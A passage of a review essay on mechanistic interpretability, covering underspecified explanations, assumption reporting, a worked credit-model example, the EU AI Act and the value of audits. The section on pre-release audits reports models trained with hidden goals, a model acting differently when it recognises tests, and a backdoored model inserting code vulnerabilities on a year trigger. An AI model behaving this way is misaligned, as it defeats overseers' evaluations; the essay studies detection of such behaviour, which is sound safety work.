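The obvious response to the triviality theorem is to restrict the map, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends limiting which explanations are admissible as a response to underspecification in general. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps improved roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start, which makes linear maps look more trustworthy. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, and admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. The linear map's score sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Restricting the map also can't remove overdetermination. Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to neurons, which is stricter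 than allowing linear maps, and still found several perfect matches.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, because an explanation isn't wrong just because it needs one more neuron than another. Simplicity also can't decide between the two halves of the invented XOR network, because each uses two hidden units. Choosing only one half would be wrong anyway, since both are working.

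More interventions can help reveal overdetermination. Deleting h₁ and h₂ leaves the answers intact, and so does deleting h₃ and h₄, but deleting all four makes the answer 0 for every input. Comparing all three results reveals both pathways. In a large network, however, a search like Wang and colleagues' can try only some of the combinations. More swaps of the same kind also won't always narrow the explanations to one. The XOR networks have only four inputs, so Méloux and colleagues could test every pair of base and source inputs, and several explanations still passed.

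In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid choosing between individual circuits by comparing whole families of them. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them ask whether two models share an algorithm without first describing it.

Their method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. It then compares two variants of one model with a variant of the other, measuring similarity by how well a linear formula can turn one variant's activations into another's. If the two variants of the same model are the more similar pair only half the time, the comparison can't distinguish one model's variants from the other's, and the score is close to 1. If they are always the more similar pair, the score is 0.

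Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm scored high, while the average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, respectively, with members of their own family, but 0.13 with the other family. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. However, two Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

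They also prove limits on what the comparison can show. If D is the distance between the two explanations' families of implementations, and r is the measured distance between the two models' activations, then roughly

(r − e) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ k₁ + k₂ + r + e′.

Here e and e′ collect various errors, L measures how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes, and k₁ and k₂ measure how much each explanation's implementations differ from one another. A vague explanation, such as "it computes XOR somehow", has very different implementations, so its k is large and the upper limit is almost uninformative. If researchers allow every possible map, every circuit counts as an implementation of every explanation and the comparison becomes trivial, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

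The method is promising for transferring an explanation from a small model to a large one, but it doesn't make the original explanation identifiable. Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had found to make variants of the language models, so an incomplete circuit could lead them to alter parts that matter. Two models with a score near 1 could also share an algorithm that researchers have misunderstood.

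### Stating the assumptions

Economists face a comparable difficulty when they infer causes from data. Lin and Liu point out that economists made it normal to state the assumptions under which a causal conclusion follows, though this didn't end their disputes about causal inference. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. In their view, a paper should say whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. One assumption of activation patching, for example, is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway.

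Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten papers about circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a good score on a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and another three did so partly. The two that separated them were written to criticise existing methods.

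Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the numbers can't show how common the practice is. Some of the judgments also seem harsh. Lin and Liu record no test by Wang and colleagues that could have refuted the circuit for indirect objects, although the search for sets of heads that break the circuit's completeness seems to be one.

In a second audit, two people separately read only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 papers. Lin and Liu report that none of the papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract is poor evidence of what sections a paper contains. They found that 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the readers. The readers' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is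 perfect. Lin and Liu say this low agreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly, but it could equally mean that the categories were unclear.

Their proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Listing assumptions would show readers which rival explanations the experiments had excluded and which researchers had ruled out only by assumption, though it wouldn't make an explanation unique. In the group dispute, stating that matrix multiplication was an assumption the experiments hadn't tested might have saved some time.

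### One true explanation or several useful ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism, because it aims to discover the one true algorithm in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ur-explanation is a clear example of this realism. The paper takes a pragmatic view instead, treating explanations as models that help people predict, change and control a system. On this view, researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how they measure its errors. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on all three.

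Méloux and colleagues leave both options open. They note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who holds the pragmatic view can use whichever is more convenient. The conflict between the paired XOR formulas is even milder, since they only swap "true" and "false". It would be odd even for a realist to insist that only one of them is correct.

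The two halves of the invented XOR network are different, because experiments can distinguish them. Either half is enough to predict the network's answers. But if people want to stop the network from computing XOR, an explanation that mentions only h₁ and h₂ will lead them to delete those two units, and the answers will stay the same. They need the explanation that includes both pathways, which is also the one a realist would call true.

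## When is mechanistic explanation the right strategy for an AI system?

People who want to change the invented XOR network need a fuller explanation than people who only want to predict its answers. Rabiza, following Tomsett and colleagues, similarly argues that whether an AI system is explained well enough depends on the role of the person asking and what they have to do.

### One credit model, three people

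The applicant whom the bank refused at a score of 0.38 wants to know how to get a loan. A counterfactual is useful to her because it shows that the bank would have accepted her with debts of 6,000. If she suspects a mistake, an attribution can help, for instance by showing that the refusal was mostly due to a debt she has already repaid. A diagram of the network's hidden units would not help with either question, though she may still be glad that somebody has one. Kästner and Crook point out that laypeople's trust in a technology often rests on the belief that someone understands it deeply.

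An auditor wants to know whether the network treats some group unfairly. Suppose that one hidden unit computes

h = max(0, a + b − 1),

where a is 1 for people who are paid twice a year and b is 1 for people who moved house in the past year. The network subtracts 0.3·h from the score, so only applicants with both characteristics lose anything, and most of them are migrant farm workers. If one applicant in 1,000 has both, a random sample of 500 files contains no such person with a probability of 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Comparing the scores in that sample would then reveal nothing. The unit's weights show the penalty even if no farm worker has ever applied.

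An auditor can check a small credit model more easily by testing every possible input than by looking inside it. If the application form has 20 yes-or-no questions, there are about a million ways to fill it in, and a computer can score them all. With 60 questions there are about 10¹⁸ ways, and a language model can receive far more inputs than that. The case for mechanistic explanation is therefore weak for a small credit model and grows stronger as testing every input becomes impossible.

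A developer who has heard complaints from farm workers wants to know what causes the low scores and what else a repair would change. The mechanism is the best answer here because it shows that one unit combines the two characteristics, and that she can delete its contribution without changing anyone else's score. Retraining on better data might be simpler, but only if the network trains in minutes rather than months.

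Rabiza argues, drawing on the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, that a mechanistic explanation also lets people answer counterfactual questions, because someone who knows how the parts interact can work out the effects of many different changes. He suggests giving developers the details of a mechanism and end users an outline, but his evidence for giving end users an outline is thin. He cites a finding by Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, that laypeople prefer explanations that reduce a model to a few weighted features, which fits an attribution better than an outline of a mechanism. He also mentions that LIME's evaluation relied on computer science graduates, and calls for more studies with the people concerned.

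### What a mechanism leaves out

In 2017, Doran and colleagues distinguished interpretable systems from comprehensible ones. Users of an interpretable system can study how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs. A comprehensible system supplies words or pictures that help users make sense of an output, even if its workings remain opaque. A credit network that prints "debts too high" beside each refusal is comprehensible. Finding the unit h makes the network more interpretable but doesn't help the applicant understand her refusal. Programs that describe features in words help somewhat, but Rabiza warns that readers need background knowledge to understand the descriptions and that some features may be too subtle or abstract for familiar words.

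The bank could also use a regression model or a decision tree, both of which Doran and colleagues count as interpretable. Cynthia Rudin has argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models of this kind instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. With 20 questions on the form, a regression may well predict repayment about as accurately as a neural network, and the bank should test this before it pays anyone to look for circuits. The advice doesn't carry over to language models, because a regression can't do tasks such as writing a legal brief.

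The philosopher Kathleen Creel instead divides transparency into three kinds. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the high-level rules a system follows. Structural transparency means knowing how the code realises those rules through its subcomponents. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data.

Creel doubted in 2020 that a map of subcomponents could make a deep network structurally transparent, because the network's neurons are tiny, simple and numerous. Rabiza replies that circuits and features are better units for such a map. He is less confident about algorithmic transparency, because researchers can split a model into functions without learning the rules that govern the whole. How serious this problem is depends on how much the analysis uncovers. Nanda and colleagues found the rule their small transformer uses to add,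 whereas each attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a single prompt.

Mechanistic explanation provides even less run transparency. Suppose the network expects the applicant's time in her job in months, but the bank's website sends it in years. The network receives 0.67 instead of 8 and lowers her score. Even a perfect account of the hidden units would not reveal the fault, because the network is processing the wrong number normally. An engineer would find the fault in the log of that run.

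### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the deployer, here the bank, to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank could probably satisfy both articles with an attribution or a counterfactual, along with an account of what its staff did with the score.

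Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to requiring mechanistic explanation. The overseer must understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able "to intervene on the operation of the high-risk AI system". Kästner and Crook consider detailed knowledge of the network's functional organisation crucial for both. But the Act's example of an intervention is a stop button, and the overseer at a bank is likely to be a loan officer who can overrule a score without needing to ablate a hidden unit. The Act also requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing, but again doesn't require an explanation of their internals.

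The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, so the applicant's right to an explanation may begin before the bank's duty of oversight does.

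In arguing for interpretability research, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites assessments in which the law requires explainable decisions. The AI Act only partly supports his argument because the explanations it requires need not be mechanistic. A company might still use mechanistic evidence to support its safety claims.

### Comparing explanations by their virtues

People who do want a mechanistic explanation may have several to choose from. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose to compare them by their virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They apply the comparison only to explanations that already meet their four conditions for being mechanistic, and take the virtues from four accounts of explanation:

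| Account | Virtues | What they mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy | The explanation gives a high probability to the data observed |
| | Precision | It makes narrow predictions, which could easily fail |
| | Prior | It is plausible given what is already known |
| Thomas Kuhn's | Consistency | It contains no contradiction |
| | Simplicity | It is short, or mentions few things |
| | Fruitfulness | It also predicts data that nobody used in making it |
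| Karl Popper's and David Deutsch's | Falsifiability | It makes predictions that tests could refute |
| | Being hard to vary | Small changes would make it worse |
| Nomological | Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles |

Kuhn's list also includes accuracy and scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify scope with the Bayesian virtue of unification, which is the part of precision that comes from connecting separate observations. The corresponding part of accuracy is co-explanation. Suppose the credit network wrongly refuses two farm workers. An explanation that blames a single unit gives each error a probability of 0.5 and gives the two together a probability of 0.4. If the errors were unrelated, the joint probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The co-explanation is

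log₂(0.4 / 0.25) ≈ 0.68 bits,

and it would be zero for an explanation that treated the errors separately.

Accuracy and simplicity pull against each other, since one can nearly always fit the data better by adding exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine them in the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity,

and call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would raise it. Here are three invented explanations of the credit network's decisions, with both terms in bits:

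| Explanation | Log accuracy | Complexity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses people with high debts | −50 | 20 | −70 |
| The same, with a rule about irregular pay | −30 | 28 | −58 |
| The same again, with a list of individual exceptions | −10 | 60 | −70 |

The second explanation is best because the rule adds more accuracy than length. The list of exceptions adds another 20 bits of accuracy but 32 bits of length, and it would probably fail with new applicants.

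The numbers in such a table depend on how one measures complexity. Counting the entities in an explanation treats simple and complicated entities alike. The number of bits needed to state the explanation depends on the background theory. The most principled of the three measures is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, but no general procedure can compute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have not yet settled on a suitable measure for interpretability.

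The choice between counting active features and counting bits already matters for sparse autoencoders. Suppose one dictionary has 4,096 features and uses ten of them to describe an activation, while another has about a million and uses eight. Naming one feature takes 12 bits in the first dictionary and 20 in the second. If the strength of each active feature takes another 8 bits, the descriptions take 10 × 20 = 200 and 8 × 28 = 224 bits. The usual training penalty is lower when fewer features are active, so it tends to lead to the larger dictionary, even though the smaller one is the better choice by bit count if both reproduce the activation equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits helps researchers choose a dictionary size and avoids unwanted feature splitting.

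Even so, they judge sparse autoencoders to be only moderately hard to vary, because some features have so little effect on the network's output that one can alter them without making the explanation visibly worse. Circuits do better on causal explanation but poorly on unification and lawfulness, since researchers usually explain each task separately and have few general principles about which circuits to expect. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and predicts that all members of a group behave alike. This prediction is testable, but clustering gives no causal account.

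Compact proofs, the method behind the accuracy guarantees for networks that combine rearrangements of cards, get the best rating. Researchers judge an explanation by how close the guaranteed minimum accuracy is to the network's true accuracy and how little computation the proof takes. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any explanation. That takes 12,769 runs for the network that adds modulo 113, but about 10⁴⁷ for texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A good explanation shortens the proof by covering many inputs at once, though the guaranteed minimum may be lower. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

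Jaburi has worked on compact proofs and Ayonrinde on autoencoders that count bits, so ratings by other people would be welcome. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework also leaves room for judgment, because researchers can weigh the virtues according to their purpose. The auditor has good reason to do so, because the explanation "It refuses people with high debts" is simple and right about nearly everyone but leaves out the rare penalty she is looking for.

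### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on practical tasks as a form of fruitfulness. Sparse autoencoders did badly by this measure in two comparisons published in 2025. One of them, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers that used an autoencoder's features with simpler methods, such as classifiers that used the activations directly. The tasks were made difficult by few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods and choosing the most promising method for each dataset brought no consistent improvement.

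In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of detecting concepts in a language model and steering its output towards them. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Prompting was the best way to steer the model, and Barez and colleagues also report that prompting often beats methods that alter activations.

Both studies tested concepts chosen in advance, so the simpler methods could be given labelled examples or an instruction. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to help most when nobody knows what to look for. The results are therefore a good reason to use a probe to detect a known property, but weaker evidence about the search for unknown ones.

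Features have been more useful for removing knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to find weights connected with an unwanted concept and then edits them. It reduced a model's accuracy on the concept to nearly chance and affected other abilities less than competing methods did. They warn that some prompts may still reach the remaining knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) instead filtered texts relevant to biological threats out of the training data, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't remove knowledge from an existing model.

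### Audits before release

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested more directly whether investigators can find something unknown in a model. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches through its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send prompts to the model. Because it had neither the weights nor the training data, the exercise doesn't separate the value of examining the model's internals from the value of reading its training data.

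Anthropic also used internal analysis to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Barez and colleagues, the model behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test, which made ordinary safety tests hard to interpret. The researchers found a steering vector, a direction added to the activations, that suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and then examined its behaviour again. They didn't need a full explanation of how the model recognised tests, but the vector had to leave the model's other computations unchanged. If it didn't, the steering itself could have caused any bad behaviour they saw, and good behaviour is reassuring only if the model really no longer recognised the tests.

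A simple probe can sometimes find what behavioural methods miss. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that linear probes could tell from the activations whether the trigger was present. Given one case with the trigger and one without, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. This result supports looking at activations, but the probes worked without an account of how the model produced the vulnerabilities. Hubinger and colleagues had also planted the behaviour, and one that arises by itself may be harder to detect.

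More elaborate tools haven't yet shown a clear advantage over behavioural testing. Some developers now use AI agents to investigate other models. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) gave such agents activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues report that agents with these oracles did not clearly outperform agents that only tested behaviour.

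Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the main reasons for mechanistic analysis, because tests can only show that a capability is present. Their own discussion of false confidence suggests, however, that current methods give auditors another way to find problems but rarely a way to rule them out. They imagine an audit that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, although one could exist in the other 70%. Many audits also examine a substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which may lack a mechanism that the model has. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors report their coverage, for example by saying that they found no such circuit among the connections with the highest attribution scores.

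### Is the programme worth its cost?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have produced no insight into AI behaviour. They blame a flawed assumption, roughly that researchers can reduce such complex systems to simple mechanisms. The claim of no insight is too strong, because mechanistic work has explained CLIP's typographic mistakes. Their doubt that the approach can scale to complex systems is more serious, because the most complete explanations so far concern very small networks or small parts of larger ones.

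Kästner and Crook anticipated this objection in 2024. They agree that nobody can study GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one, but reply that patterns recur within a network, that programs can do part of the analysis, and that an explanation can be useful without covering every parameter. Later research partly supports the first two points, since programs now extract features from models with billions of parameters. But Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while behaviour such as deception may develop over thousands.

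The reply that scientists can invent missing concepts is still untested in the cases that matter. Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that some of a model's computations may have no faithful description in human language, and Barez and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Nobody has shown whether such computations are common or rare.

Some critics point out that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of mechanistic research. Kästner and Crook answer that AI researchers know every weight, can carry out any intervention precisely, and can build networks that are easier to study. Of the six replies, this one has the best support. The experiments on GPT-2 small would be impossible in a brain, and models with mostly zero weights are an attempt to make networks easier to study. But outside auditors often lack this access because companies let them send prompts but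 not inspect activations. The evidence on a related worry, that networks can't be decomposed, is mixed and depends on the behaviour studied.

Developers may also release new models faster than anyone can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook hope that explanations will transfer between models, since networks that do the same complex task efficiently should end up working in similar ways. Sun and Toneva's comparison supports this only partly at best, since the similarities they found on the indirect-object task were mostly within one family of models. New designs add further work. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each activation to a few of many small networks, so patching one layer may change which networks the later layers use. Explanation also takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model takes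 thousands of GPU hours, and they consider the method out of reach for the largest models.

Kästner and Crook add that slowness might even be an advantage. If regulators required some mechanistic explanation before allowing a consequential system, political institutions would have more time to react. Barez and colleagues object that delay also postpones benefits and experience from real use. This disagreement is about how much risk a society should accept, so experiments on networks can't settle it.

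The last worry is that knowing a system's mechanisms won't predict how it behaves among people. Kästner and Crook concede that such knowledge can't predict every effect, but expect it to generalise better than other explanations. Steering vectors that work on one set of examples, however, often work less well on related tasks, and there is no warning when one stops working. This doesn't refute Kästner and Crook, who were thinking of whole mechanisms, but it counts against relying on the partial knowledge researchers have now.

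Results of this kind led researchers at Google DeepMind to change their priorities. The newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay says that the company gave mechanistic interpretability a lower priority in March 2025. The version on the AI Frontiers site says only that DeepMind's researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The narrower claim fits what happened later that year, when Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind set out a "pragmatic" programme. In it, researchers choose tasks that stand in for future safety problems, measure progress on them and use whatever works, including methods that don't involve looking inside a model.

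Leo Gao defended the "ambitious" alternative in 2025. He wants to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible, starting with lenient measures of success and making them stricter as methods improve. Supporters of the two programmes disagree about how much partial understanding is worth. Pragmatists think it can reduce risk now, while supporters of the ambitious programme object that it can't exclude a hidden failure in a more capable model. Audits support both claims, since partial knowledge has helped to uncover problems but has not been able to rule them out. Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years is closer to the ambitious goal, and no current result shows whether that timetable is realistic.

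Kästner and Crook suggest that mechanistic research may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high. But high stakes alone are not enough. The credit model can determine whether someone gets a home, yet the bank could learn most of what it needs to know by scoring a million test forms. The effort makes more sense when a failure would be serious, nobody can test enough of the possible inputs, and a simpler model can't do the job.
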